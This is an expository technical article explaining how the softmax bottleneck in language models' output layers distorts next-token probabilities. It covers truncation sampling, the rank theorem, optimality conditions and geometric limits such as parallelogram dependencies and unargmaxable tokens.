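# The softmax bottleneck as a cause of distorted next-token probabilities in language models

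## How a language model turns a context into next-token probabilities

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text, called the context, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A token is a word or part of a word, and a model's vocabulary, the full list of tokens it can produce, usually has tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. Chatbots and coding agents write by computing these probabilities, drawing a token from them, adding it to the context, and repeating the process.

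Those probabilities do not exactly match real text. Models give some probability to words that no writer would use in that position, and a program that repeatedly samples from the full distribution will eventually pick one. One suspected cause is a limit called the softmax bottleneck. The model's last layer computes scores for the whole vocabulary from a single, much shorter list of numbers, so it cannot produce every possible distribution.

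### From hidden state to probabilities

*Turning Up the Heat* (2024), by Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, includes a context that defines a rainbow and breaks off after "refraction, reflection, and dispersion of". The network's layers turn this text into a vector h of d numbers, called the hidden state. The next-token probabilities depend on the context only through these d numbers.

The last layer holds one vector of the same length for each token in the vocabulary, the token's output vector. Stacked as rows, the V output vectors form the output matrix W, which also goes by the names LM head, unembedding and softmax matrix. To score a token, the layer takes the dot product of its output vector with h: multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the results. The score is the token's logit. It can be any number, positive or negative, so one more step has to turn the V logits into probabilities.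 The softmax function exponentiates each logit and divides by the sum of all the exponentials:

p̂ = softmax(Wh), that is, p̂ᵢ = exp(wᵢ · h) / Σⱼ exp(wⱼ · h)

Here wᵢ is the output vector of token i, and p̂ is the model distribution.

A made-up layer with d = 2 and three tokens shows the arithmetic. Let h = (2, 1), and let the output vectors be (2, 1) for "light", (1, 1) for "sunlight" and (−1, 1) for "water". The logits are 5, 3 and −1. Their exponentials are about 148.4, 20.1 and 0.4, and dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 87.9%, 11.9% and 0.2%.

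In the real case, Nguyen and colleagues report 98.3% for "light", 1.3% for "sunlight" and 0.1% for "water". "Light" is about 76 times as probable as "sunlight", so its logit is higher by the natural logarithm of 76, or 4.3. The probabilities determine only the differences between logits. Kadav, Flores and colleagues (2026) note in *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization* that subtracting the same vector from every row of W shifts all the logits equally and leaves every probability unchanged. Some models add a step before the softmax. Google's Gemma 4, for instance, passes its logits through a function that caps their size.

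In current models, the vocabulary has far more tokens than the hidden state has dimensions. The first two rows below come from Kadav and colleagues, the third from the technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), and the last from Moonshot's model card for *Kimi K3*.

| Model | Vocabulary size V | Hidden size d | Tokens per hidden number (V/d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 248,320 | 2,560 | 97 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 201,088 | 2,880 | 70 |
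| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | about 128,000 | 7,168 | 18 |
| Kimi K3 | about 160,000 | 7,168 | 22 |

The hidden size d grows more slowly than the parameter count. Kimi K3 has about 700 times as many parameters as Qwen3.5-4B, but its hidden state is less than three times as long. Increasing d also enlarges the output matrix W, which has V × d entries. In Qwen3.5-4B, W has 636 million weights, about a sixth of the model's nominal size.

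### Cross-entropy and the distribution that minimises it

Developers first train a model only to predict text, which produces a base model. At each position in the training text, the training program takes the probability the model gave to the actual next token and computes the loss −log p̂(token). If the rainbow sentence continues with "light", the loss is −ln 0.983, or 0.017, and if it continues with "water", the loss is 6.9. The average loss over the training text is the cross-entropy, and an optimisation algorithm adjusts the weights step by step to lower it.

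Suppose that one context occurs ten times in the training data, and that "light" follows it seven times, "water" twice and "sound" once. The average loss over these ten occurrences is lowest, at 0.802, when the model's probabilities equal the observed frequencies of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Probabilities of 0.6, 0.25 and 0.15 would give an average loss of 0.825. The result holds in general, because the average loss exceeds its minimum by Σ qᵢ log(qᵢ/p̂ᵢ), where q stands for the observed frequencies and p̂ for the model's probabilities. This sum, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is never negative and is zero only when p̂ equals q.

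The observed frequencies make up the empirical next-token distribution. A token's probability in this distribution is the number of times the token follows the context, divided by the number of times the context occurs. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (Izzo, 2026) is a study based on this distribution. A model that could represent any function of its input would become a lookup table of these frequencies if trained perfectly.

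No real model exactly matches the distribution it is trained on. One reason is that an exponential is never zero, so the softmax gives every token in the vocabulary some probability in every context, including tokens that never followed that context. Training does little to push these probabilities toward zero. The loss grows without bound as the probability of a token that does occur approaches zero, but a little probability on a token that never occurs adds almost nothing to the loss. Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022), in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, describe the result as hedging, in which the model spreads a little probability over every token.

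### Measuring the gap between two distributions

Total variation distance puts a number on how far apart two distributions are. Take the absolute difference in probability for each token, add these up and halve the sum:

TV(p, q) = ½ Σᵢ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

The frequencies above (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and the alternative (0.6, 0.25, 0.15) differ by 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05, and the distance between them is 0.1. Turning one distribution into the other therefore requires moving a tenth of the probability. The distance ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no token in common.

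Even a small distance from the target distribution can ruin generated text. If a model gives each of 200,000 unsuitable tokens a probability of one in ten million, together they hold 2% of the probability and add only 0.02 to the distance from a target that rules them all out. But a program that draws 200 tokens in a row from such distributions has a 98% chance of picking at least one unsuitable token. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) blamed the incoherence of text sampled from GPT-2 on this "unreliable tail" of tens of thousands of individually improbable tokens whose combined probability is too high.

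### Temperature and truncation

Programs that generate text rarely sample from the model's distribution unchanged. The most common adjustment is temperature, a number that divides every logit before the softmax. A temperature of 1 changes nothing, lower values concentrate probability on the leading tokens, and higher values flatten the distribution. In the rainbow example, raising the temperature from 1 to 3 lowers the probability of "light" from 98.3% to 34.4% and raises that of "sunlight" from 1.3% to 8.1%. The combined probability of the six leading tokens that Nguyen and colleagues list falls from 99.9% to about 54%, and the rest goes to less likely tokens. *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (La Rosa, 2026) reports that default temperatures mostly lie between 0.6 and 1.0.

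Truncation sampling removes tokens in the tail whose probability the model has likely overestimated. It selects a set of allowed tokens, sets the probability of all others to zero, divides the remaining probabilities by their sum so that they add up to 1, and samples from the result. Truncation methods differ only in how they select the set. Eta sampling, for example, uses the entropy of the distribution, H = −Σ p̂ᵢ log p̂ᵢ, which measures how spread out the distribution is. A uniform distribution over n tokens has entropy log n.

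In an invented example, the context "The cat sat on the" has these next-token probabilities: "mat" 0.50, "floor" 0.20, "sofa" 0.12, "of" 0.08, "roof" 0.06, "piano" 0.03, "seven" 0.01. The distribution's entropy is 1.45 nats. The settings in the table were chosen so that the methods give different results.

| Method | Tokens it keeps | Setting | Kept in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k | the k most probable | k = 2 | mat, floor |
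| Epsilon | all with probability above ε | ε = 0.1 | mat, floor, sofa |
| Eta | all with probability above the smaller of ε and √ε · exp(−H) | ε = 0.1, so the cut-off is 0.075 | mat, floor, sofa, of |
| Top-p (nucleus) | the smallest set of most probable tokens whose total reaches p | p = 0.95 | mat, floor, sofa, of, roof |
| Min-p | all with at least a set fraction of the top token's probability | fraction 0.05, so the cut-off is 0.025 | mat, floor, sofa, of, roof, piano |

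The cut-offs are much lower with a real vocabulary. Hewitt and colleagues, who introduced epsilon and eta sampling, suggest an ε of about 0.0009 for eta sampling.

The choice of method matters most when the distribution is very peaked or very flat. After "Donald", one version of GPT-2 gives "Trump" a probability of 0.96, so top-p at 0.95 discards every other continuation, however reasonable. After "The", the same setting keeps more than ten thousand tokens. A fixed ε would have to be impractically small to keep that many, so Hewitt and colleagues let the eta cut-off fall as entropy rises. Min-p sets the cut-off at a fraction of the most likely token's probability. In the rainbow example at temperature 3, a fraction of 0.1 puts the cut-off at 3.44%, which leaves only "light" and "sunlight", whereas top-p at 0.9 also keeps "a" and "moisture".

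Top-p and min-p can also keep different tokens depending on whether the program applies them before or after temperature, as La Rosa notes. Top-k keeps the same tokens either way, because temperature never changes their ranking. Developers switch truncation on and off by task. For example, Moonshot tested Kimi K3 at temperature 1.0 with top-p at 0.95 on single-step questions, and with top-p at 1.0, which discards nothing, on agentic tasks.

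All five methods keep the top of the ranking and cut the rest, which is a weakness when an unsuitable token ranks above a suitable one. In the example, "of" ranks above "roof", even though "of" cannot follow "The cat sat on the" in any normal sentence, so no setting of any of the methods can keep "roof" and drop "of". *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Koller and colleagues, 2023) makes the same objection to thresholds in general.

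### What counts as a distortion

A distortion is a difference between the model's distribution and a target distribution that persists when developers retrain the same network from different random starting weights. The effects of temperature and truncation do not count, because they are deliberate changes made after the model has produced its distribution.

The natural target is the true distribution p*, the probabilities with which tokens really follow a context. Its support is the set of tokens with a true probability above zero, and tokens outside it are unsuitable. But nobody can look up p*. Finlayson and colleagues concede that it is unclear what "true distribution" means for natural language, and they use the process that generates internet text as a stand-in.

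Researchers can compute the empirical next-token distribution by counting, and for a context that occurs thousands of times it should be close to the true distribution. It is a poor guide for rare contexts. Most strings of twenty or more tokens occur only once in a training corpus, and then the empirical distribution puts all its probability on a single token. Izzo gives the example of a context ending in "there are some pretty serious challenges, like", which occurs once in the training data of the model under study. The model's prediction has an entropy of 6.15, as spread out as a uniform choice among about 470 tokens, and its total variation distance from the empirical distribution rounds to 1.00, the maximum. Yet a wide spread is plainly a better prediction of what people write after "like" than certainty about one word. A third option, which avoids this problem, is to invent a source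 of text whose probabilities are known exactly and measure a model against that.

Finlayson and colleagues write that the sources of overestimated probabilities "are likely many". The candidates are these:

- Finite data. A corpus is a sample, and for most contexts it holds too few continuations to pin down their probabilities.
- The last layer. With d far below V, some distributions lie outside what softmax(Wh) can produce, whatever the hidden state.
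- The rest of the network. A hidden state that gives the right distribution may exist, and the earlier layers may still be unable to compute it from the context.
- Optimisation. Training may stop short of the best weights the network could have, or end up somewhere that depends on the random start and the order of the data. The last layer can play a part here as well: Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Lost in Backpropagation*, argue that it compresses the error signal on its way back to the earlier layers, a separate matter from what it can express.
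- Later training as an assistant. This stage rewards good answers, and matching the frequencies of web text is no longer the goal. It can change the tail considerably. La Rosa compared two assistants built on the same base model, Llama-3.1-8B and Hermes-3-8B. Between temperatures 0.7 and 1.3, the first lost 38 percentage points on a multiple-choice test and the second 19.
- A learned character or persona. A model that has come to write as a particular kind of speaker, a polite assistant for instance, will favour that speaker's words even where text in general would go another way.

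## What the last layer cannot express, and the shape of the error it leaves

The limit on the last layer follows from the sizes of its matrices, so we can prove it without training a model. The proof covers all contexts together. If the true probabilities vary in too many independent ways, the model must get the probabilities wrong in at least one context, but the proof does not identify the context or the tokens, or give the size of the error. To find those, we have to look at how training picks the best available distribution in each context.

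### The rank theorem

The rank of a table of numbers is the smallest number of its rows needed to build every row by scaling and adding. A table with rows (1, 2, 3), (2, 4, 6), (1, 1, 1) and (3, 5, 7) has rank 2, because the second row is twice the first and the fourth is the third plus twice the first. The rank cannot exceed the number of rows or the number of columns.

Yang, Dai and colleagues (2017), in *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck*, put the true distribution into such a table, A, with a row for each context and a column for each token. Each entry is the logarithm of the token's true probability in that context. They then ask whether a model with hidden size d can reproduce A:

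1. Stack the hidden states for all contexts as the rows of a table H. The logits for all contexts are then the product HWᵀ. Each row of this product is a weighted sum of the d columns of W, with the d numbers of the hidden state as weights, so its rank is at most d.
2. The softmax turns logits into log-probabilities by the rule log p̂ᵢ = wᵢ · h − log Σⱼ exp(wⱼ · h). The last term is the same for every token, so the step only subtracts some multiple of the row (1, 1, ..., 1) from each row of logits.
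3. The d columns of W and the all-ones row therefore suffice to build every row of the model's log-probabilities, and the rank of that table is at most d + 1.
4. If A has a rank above d + 1, the two tables cannot be equal, so the model's distribution is wrong in at least one context.

The proof holds for any H, and the earlier layers enter it only through H, so more depth, more data or a different architecture below the last layer cannot remove the limit on rank. Kanai, Yamanaka and colleagues (2018), in *Sigsoftmax*, trace this limit to the exponential function. The logarithm undoes the exponential, so the log-probabilities in each context are the logits plus a constant shared by all tokens. Some models also add a bias term, a fixed number for each token, to the logits, which raises the limit by at most one.

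Adding a constant to each row of A does not affect the softmax output and changes the rank of A by at most one. Yang and colleagues also prove a converse, that if d is at least as large as the lowest rank obtainable in this way, then some H and W reproduce the source exactly, and a sufficiently flexible network could compute that H.

The measured ranks of models' log-probabilities agree with the theorem. Yang and colleagues estimated a rank of 400 for a model with a hidden size of 400 and a vocabulary of 10,000. Finlayson and colleagues ran GPT-2 XL (hidden size 1,600, vocabulary 50,257) on more and more contexts, and the rank rose to 1,600 and then stopped increasing.

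A toy model from the same paper illustrates the ceiling. It has d = 1 and three tokens, whose output vectors are the numbers 0.55, 0.71 and 0.29. If the hidden state is h, the log-probability of token 2 exceeds that of token 1 by 0.16h and that of token 3 by 0.42h, so the second gap is always about 2.6 times the first. If token 2 is really twice as likely as each of the other two in some context, the gaps are both log 2, and the model cannot match them.

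### Whether natural language exceeds the limit

The theorem has consequences only if the true table has a rank above d + 1. This cannot happen in a model that predicts single characters, with a few dozen characters in its vocabulary and a hidden size in the hundreds. For Qwen3.5-4B, d + 1 is 2,561, and the true table could have a rank of up to 248,320.

Yang and colleagues hypothesise that the table for natural language is high-rank. They cannot prove this without access to p*, so they argue that it is plausible. Language depends heavily on context. After "north", the words "korea" and "korean" are likely in a news article on international politics and unlikely in a textbook on US domestic history. A low rank would also mean that people form every meaning by adding and subtracting a few hundred basic ones, and linguistics and cognitive science have no obvious candidate for such a set. They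 also cite their own high-rank model, a mixture of several softmaxes, which predicted text better than standard models did.

Dependence on context does not imply high rank, though. A layer with d = 2 can produce infinitely many distributions, and a single hidden number could raise "korea" and "korean" together whenever a text is about world politics. High rank requires thousands of such adjustments, none of which is a combination of the others. The argument about basic ingredients is also weaker now, because it assumed hidden sizes in the hundreds and Kimi K3 has a hidden size of 7,168.

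The hypothesis is almost certainly true in the strict sense. A variation of one part in a billion can raise the rank as much as a large one, so small irregularities can give almost any big table of real-world numbers full rank. The bottleneck's importance depends on how much of the variation lies beyond the first d + 1 dimensions.

Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Why do small language models underperform?*, counted which tokens follow each four-token context in three text collections. They put the resulting probabilities in a table and computed how well tables of lower rank, meaning fewer dimensions, could approximate it. The error fell by half with 1,000 or 2,000 dimensions, but became negligible only after 10,000 to 15,000.

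These figures probably overstate the number of dimensions a language model needs, because they come from a table of probabilities instead of log-probabilities. If a source has V contexts, each always followed by a different token, every row of its probability table holds a single 1 and the table has rank V. A softmax layer with d = 2 can still approximate this table arbitrarily closely. In Godey and Artzi's construction, the output vectors lie at different points on a circle, and the hidden state points toward the correct token's vector and is long enough to give that token nearly all the probability. Many four-token contexts occur only once in a corpus, and each contributes a row with a single 1. Izzo fitted logits of limited rank directly to about 84,000 contexts and came close to the observed frequencies, but whether this holds for many more contexts is an open question.

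### A lower bound on the error, and what it measures

The Eckart–Young theorem gives the smallest possible error of a low-rank approximation. One can write any table as a sum of rank-1 tables, ordered by size, and the sizes σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ ... are the table's singular values. The best approximation of rank r keeps the r largest pieces, and its total squared error is the sum of the squares of the others. Finlayson and colleagues apply this to the log-probabilities, with r = d + 1:

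Σ (log p* − log p̂)² ≥ σ²₍d+2₎ + σ²₍d+3₎ + ...

The sum on the left runs over all contexts and tokens. The actual error can be larger than the bound, because each row of the model's table must also be a valid distribution.

The bound is poorly suited to judging a language model because it weights every token equally, whereas cross-entropy weights each token's log-probability by how often the token occurs. Suppose a token has a true probability of one in a billion and the model gives it one in a million. The squared log error is 47.7, but the average loss rises by only about a millionth of a nat. If two tokens each have a true probability of 0.5 and the model gives them 0.25 and 0.75, their squared log errors add up to only 0.64, but the loss rises by 0.14. A model trained on cross-entropy will therefore not generally learn the table that attains the bound.

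Godey and colleagues derived a link between singular values and training loss, which they describe as "not particularly strong". It puts an upper limit on the extra loss that a small d causes when the contexts have ideal representations, so it doesn't show that a small d must add much loss. Their experiment suggests that the extra loss is often modest. They froze the small open model Pythia-1B, trained output matrices of restricted rank on top of it, and compared the loss with how closely a matrix of that rank could approximate the original. Performance began to worsen only when the approximation error exceeded about 0.6 of the original matrix's size.

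The bound also fails where the true probability is zero, since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that "ate" might have zero probability after "I went to the". If so, any positive probability the model assigns it, however small, is infinitely wrong on a logarithmic scale. Yang and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that every token has some chance of occurring in every context, "to account for errors and flexibility in natural language".

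Replacing the zeros with tiny positive numbers does not help much, because the bound then depends on the numbers chosen. Suppose there are 1,000 tokens and 1,000 contexts, and each context has its own near-certain next token, with the remaining probability ε spread evenly over the other tokens. For d = 2, the bound on the total squared error is about 190,000 when ε is one in a thousand and about 761,000 when ε is one in a billion. But the circle construction can give the near-certain token exactly the right probability, which leaves a total variation distance of at most ε. Shrinking ε from one in a thousand to one in a billion therefore quadruples the bound, even though the distance the model can achieve falls by a factor of a million.

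### The best available distribution for one context

A more useful description of the error comes from the training loss itself. Take a single context with true distribution p*, hold W fixed, and look for the hidden state h with the lowest expected loss. Since the true probabilities add up to 1, the expected loss is

L(h) = −Σᵢ p*ᵢ log p̂ᵢ = −Σᵢ p*ᵢ (wᵢ · h) + log Σⱼ exp(wⱼ · h)

The gradient of the first term with respect to h is −Σᵢ p*ᵢ wᵢ. The gradient of the second is Σⱼ exp(wⱼ · h) wⱼ divided by Σⱼ exp(wⱼ · h), which is Σⱼ p̂ⱼ wⱼ. At the minimum they cancel:

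Σᵢ p̂ᵢ wᵢ = Σᵢ p*ᵢ wᵢ, that is, Wᵀp̂ = Wᵀp*

This condition means that the average of the output vectors weighted by the model's probabilities equals their average weighted by the true probabilities. The loss is convex in h, so any h that satisfies the condition is a global minimum. Finlayson and colleagues derive the condition and use it to build a decoding method called basis-aware sampling.

The condition fixes d numbers, and the requirement that probabilities add up to 1 fixes one more. Otherwise, p̂ can differ from p*. The remaining error, p* − p̂, lies entirely in directions that Wᵀ maps to zero. In Qwen3.5-4B, it can vary in at least 245,759 of 248,320 dimensions. Further training of the earlier layers would not reduce this error, because the average error signal that reaches h, Wᵀ(p̂ − p*), is already zero.

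The condition also implies that p̂ has the highest entropy of all distributions with the right average output vector. To see why, take any distribution q with that average. Its cross-entropy with the model, −Σ qᵢ log p̂ᵢ, depends on q only through the average output vector, so it is the same as for q = p̂, where it equals the entropy of p̂. The entropy of q never exceeds its cross-entropy with another distribution, so it is at most the entropy of p̂. Since p* is one such q, the distribution of an ideally trained model with a softmax bottleneck is at least as spread out as the true one.

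All this assumes that the network can produce any hidden state for any context, independently of the others, and that training has converged on the true distribution. Real networks compute all their hidden states with shared weights, and developers stop training before the loss reaches its minimum. If a context occurs only once in the training data, a model could meet the condition for the observed distribution only by memorising the text, so the condition is most realistic for contexts that occur many times. The condition also takes a different form in models that cap their logits, such as Gemma 4.

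Developers train W along with everything else, and this adds a condition that links contexts. Using the gradient for W that Godey and Artzi give, one finds that at the optimum

Σ_c f_c (p̂ᵢ(c) − p*ᵢ(c)) h_c = 0 for every token i

where f_c is the frequency of context c and h_c is its hidden state. If the layer has a bias term, which acts like a hidden number that is always 1, the overestimates and underestimates of each token cancel out over the whole training text. A token that gets too much probability in some contexts must then get too little in others.

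### The toy model's impossible token

Suppose that, in some context, the three tokens of the toy model have true probabilities of about 0, 0.70 and 0.30. The model can adjust only one number, and this table shows the results of different values. The loss shown is the expected loss under the true distribution.

| h | Token 1 (0.55) | Token 2 (0.71) | Token 3 (0.29) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.72 | 1.80 |
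| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.10 |
| 2.55 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 1.02 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.08 | 1.08 |
| 10 | 0.17 | 0.82 | 0.01 | 1.46 |
| True distribution | 0 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.61 |

The best choice is h = 2.55, which gives a third of the probability to token 1, even though it never occurs. Token 1's output number lies between the other two, so its logit does too, and it can never be the least likely token. A larger h would lower token 1's probability, but it would lower token 3's much faster, and token 3 occurs 30% of the time.

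The average output number is 0.33 × 0.55 + 0.50 × 0.71 + 0.17 × 0.29, or about 0.585, under the model, and 0.70 × 0.71 + 0.30 × 0.29, or about 0.584, under the true distribution. The difference comes from rounding, so the condition from the previous section holds. With three tokens and d = 1, the error must lie along a single direction, (−0.42, 0.26, 0.16). Whenever this model overestimates token 1 at its optimum, it underestimates the other two in the ratio 26 to 16.

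The example exaggerates the problem by using only one dimension. On a line, one of three tokens has to be in the middle. With d = 2, the three output vectors can form a triangle, so no token is between the others. Real models have thousands of dimensions, but they also have tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens to place.

### The rank limit and the missing zeros

The softmax never outputs an exact zero, so every token would keep some probability even with a layer where d = V, which could set every logit separately. This defect of the softmax function in general is easy to mistake for an effect of the bottleneck.

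The two limits differ in how close they let the model get to the true distribution. In the toy example, a full-rank layer can make the probability of token 1 as small as needed while keeping tokens 2 and 3 at 0.70 and 0.30. Setting token 1's logit 20 below token 2's, for instance, gives token 1 a probability of about one in a billion. With d = 1, no hidden state brings the model near the true distribution. The model puts 0.33 on token 1 because it cannot otherwise keep token 3 reasonably likely, and unlimited training would not remove this error.

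The softmax bottleneck explains the probability a trained model gives to an unsuitable token only where the model cannot lower it without also distorting the probabilities of suitable tokens. Such probability alone is not evidence of a rank limit, because a full-rank model would also leave some if training stopped before the token's logit was low enough. As the circle construction shows, a low-rank layer can in some contexts push the probabilities of unsuitable tokens as close to zero as a full-rank layer can.

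### Whether the errors must fall in the tail

The rank theorem does not determine where the errors fall, and the condition at the optimum allows them to fall on likely tokens. The toy model's output of (0.33, 0.50, 0.17) is also its best fit to a quite different true distribution, about (0.78, 0.22, 0), because the average output number is again 0.585. Most of the error is then on the two most likely tokens, and the model ranks the most likely one second, with less than half of its true probability.

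In both cases the impossible token gets a substantial probability, and the model's distribution is more spread out than the true one. In general, a true zero always becomes a positive probability, and the entropy of an ideally trained model is never lower than the true entropy. But higher entropy does not mean that every unlikely token gets too much probability. The errors across the vocabulary add up to zero, and a rare but suitable token can lose probability while an unsuitable one gains it.

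Training W could confine the errors to the tail, provided there are enough dimensions to get the likely tokens right. Mistakes on common tokens add far more to the loss than mistakes on rare ones, so training probably uses the available dimensions mainly for the common ones. Godey and Artzi prove that two dimensions are enough to give the most likely token in each context its correct probability, to any precision. Basri and Jacobs (2026), in *The Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens*, extend this to the m most likely tokens. Their bounds show that even a randomly chosen output matrix allows accurate probabilities for rather large values of m, and their tests on random and trained matrices support this. They also derive an upper limit on the number of probabilities that any trained output matrix can specify.

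These results concern what a suitable hidden state could achieve, but the hidden state that gets the top tokens right is not necessarily the one that minimises the loss. In the toy model, h = 5 raises the probability of token 2 to 0.64, much closer to its true value of 0.70 than the 0.50 it has at the loss-minimising h. The loss is higher, however, because the probability of token 3 falls to 0.08.

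## Which distributions are out of reach and which are not

Modeling text may never require most of the distributions that the softmax bottleneck rules out. For a given output matrix W and a single context, the missing distributions are those that no hidden state can produce. No network with that output matrix can produce them, whatever its earlier layers compute.

### Relations between output vectors

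Suppose some numbers c₁, ..., c_V, not all zero, add up to zero, and the output vectors satisfy Σᵢ cᵢwᵢ = 0. The mathematical name for such a relation is an affine dependence. Taking the dot product with h gives Σᵢ cᵢ(wᵢ · h) = 0. The constant that the softmax subtracts from every logit drops out, because the c's add up to zero. So

Σᵢ cᵢ log p̂ᵢ = 0

for every hidden state. The converse also holds: if a distribution without zeros satisfies every equation of this kind, some hidden state produces it.

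In the three-token toy model, token 1's output number (0.55) is a weighted average of those of tokens 2 and 3, 0.62 × 0.71 + 0.38 × 0.29. The probability of token 1 is therefore p̂₂^0.62 × p̂₃^0.38 in every context.

Qwen3.5-4B has at least 245,759 independent equations like this. But if its output vectors have no special arrangement, each equation involves at least d + 2 = 2,562 tokens, and in most contexts nearly all of these will be in the tail. An equation distorts the probabilities more visibly when it involves only a few tokens and some of them are plausible in the same context.

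This can take two forms for four points in a plane, no three of which lie on a line. Either the four are the corners of a quadrilateral whose diagonals cross, or one lies inside the triangle formed by the other three. Radon's theorem extends this to higher dimensions. Any d + 2 points in d dimensions can be split into two groups whose convex hulls meet, where the convex hull of a group is the set of all weighted averages of its points. Researchers have looked for both forms in language models.

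### Opposite corners of a parallelogram

Chang and McCallum (2022), in *Softmax Bottleneck Makes Language Models Unable to Represent Multi-mode Word Distributions*, study the crossing diagonals. In their main example, a jester has debated whether to bow first to the king or to the woman, and the sentence breaks off at "the jester decided on the". "King" and "woman" should each get a probability of about 0.4. Models tend to learn output vectors in which the step from "man" to "woman" resembles the step from "king" to "queen". If the two steps are identical, the four vectors form a parallelogram, with "king" and "woman" at opposite corners:

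w(king) + w(woman) = w(queen) + w(man)

and therefore

p̂(king) × p̂(woman) = p̂(queen) × p̂(man)

If "king" and "woman" both have probability q, the product on the right is q². The other two probabilities have the same product, so they add up to at least 2q. All four then add up to at least 4q, so q can be at most one quarter. More generally, the square roots of the probabilities of "king" and "woman" can add up to at most 1. For example, if "king" has probability 0.64, "woman" can have at most 0.04.

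Chang and McCallum illustrate the problem with an output that gives "woman" 0.5, "queen" 0.2 and "man" 0.1. If the four word embeddings form an exact parallelogram, "king" must then get 0.04, a tenth of what it should have. "King" and "woman" also can't both rank above "queen" and "man", because the parallelogram makes the logits of each pair add up to the same total.

Suppose that "king" and "woman" each have a true probability of one half. If the layer can suppress all words except "king", "queen", "man" and "woman", an ideally trained model gives each of these four a probability of one quarter. This even split has the same average output vector as the true distribution, the centre of the parallelogram, and the highest entropy of any distribution over the four words with that average. Its total variation distance from the true distribution is 0.5. "King" and "queen" share a side of the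 parallelogram, so the layer can divide nearly all the probability between them in any ratio. A distribution with two peaks is therefore a problem only if other words occupy the space between the peaks.

Training can favour parallelograms because a context about a man makes "king" likelier than "queen" and "man" likelier than "woman" by similar factors, and a parallelogram lets a single change in the hidden state produce both effects. Chang and McCallum see a conflict between learning such analogies and ranking words freely. They also point out that a larger hidden size does not remove the limit by itself, because four vectors on a parallelogram obey the equation even if d exceeds V. Unlike the limit in the rank theorem, this one depends on where training puts the vectors. A larger d does give training more freedom to move the vectors off the parallelogram, if the text contains enough choices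 like the jester's to make that worthwhile.

Real output vectors form parallelograms only approximately. If w(king) + w(woman) exceeds w(queen) + w(man) by a small vector ε, the equation becomes

log [p̂(king) p̂(woman) / (p̂(queen) p̂(man))] = h · ε

To give "king" and "woman" 0.49 each and the other two 0.01 each, the layer needs h · ε = 2 ln 49, or about 7.8. If ε has length 0.5, the hidden state must extend 15.6 units in the direction of ε, which also shifts the logits of other tokens. Chang and McCallum's second theorem states that the layer cannot make some probabilities very small if the length of h has an upper limit. Most current models have such a limit because they normalise the hidden state before the last layer. By the same theorem, if "woman" and "man" had almost the same output vector, the layer could not give one a high probability and the other a low one.

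Chang and McCallum tested the idea by replacing the last layer of GPT-2 and of BERT, a model that fills in missing words. They started from Yang and colleagues' mixture of softmaxes, which computes several hidden states for each context, applies a softmax to each, and averages the resulting distributions. One softmax can then peak at "king" and another at "woman". Their version, the multi-facet softmax, builds these hidden states from more of the network's internal vectors and uses separate hidden states for different parts of the vocabulary.

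Chang and McCallum measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss. In GPT-2, the multi-facet softmax's gain over an ordinary softmax was about 15% of the gap between GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Medium, which has three times as many parameters. They report that the multi-facet softmax improved perplexity twice as much as the plain mixture did in both GPT-2 and BERT, although the gains in BERT were much smaller.

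Some results link the gain to multiple peaks. Where the candidate words formed an analogy, such as Paris, France, Berlin and Germany, perplexity fell from 2.3 to 1.7. The gain was 2.5 times as large on non-English text, where GPT-2's word vectors capture similarity less well. It was three times as large in the 10% of contexts where the new layer's hidden states differed most from each other, but this is weaker evidence because those are the contexts in which the new layer behaves least like an ordinary softmax.

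The new layer also has extra parameters and uses more of the network, so part of the gain may be unrelated to parallelograms. Chang and McCallum left open how much the method would help a model the size of GPT-3.

### Tokens that can never come first

Demeter, Kimmel and Downey described the other arrangement, a point surrounded by others, in *Stolen Probability* (2020). Suppose the output vector of token t lies inside the convex hull of the others, so that w_t = Σᵢ aᵢwᵢ with positive weights aᵢ that sum to 1. The token's logit is then the same weighted average of the other tokens' logits, so it can never be the largest, and a program that always picks the most likely token would never produce t.

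The token's probability is p̂_t = Πᵢ p̂ᵢ^aᵢ, a weighted geometric mean. Its maximum over all distributions is 1/(1 + exp(H)), where H is the entropy of the weights. This maximum is 1/3 for a token midway between two others and 1% for one that is an even average of 99 others. Token 1 in the toy model can never have a probability above 34%.

The same equation can also give a token too much probability. If two suitable tokens each have a probability of 0.3, a token whose output embedding is midway between theirs also gets 0.3, even if it makes no sense in the context. This effect matters more for the question of unsuitable words, because giving probability to a token that should be impossible harms generated text more than giving too little to a token that should be likely.

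Chang and McCallum repeat an example from Demeter and colleagues that if the vector for "UMass" is 0.2 times the vector for "University" plus 0.2 times the vector for "Massachusetts", the rare word cannot outrank both of the common ones. But because the weights add up to 0.4, the logit of "UMass" is at most 0.4 times the larger of the common words' logits, so it is guaranteed to be lower only if that larger logit is positive.

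The effect seems to matter mainly in small models. Demeter and colleagues found that recurrent language models gave less probability to words inside the hull than a model based on counts of short word sequences did. Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, note that this difference began to fade as the hidden size grew to 200. Demeter and colleagues also used an approximate method to identify words inside the hull, and it found only 68% of them in a ten-dimensional check against an exact algorithm.

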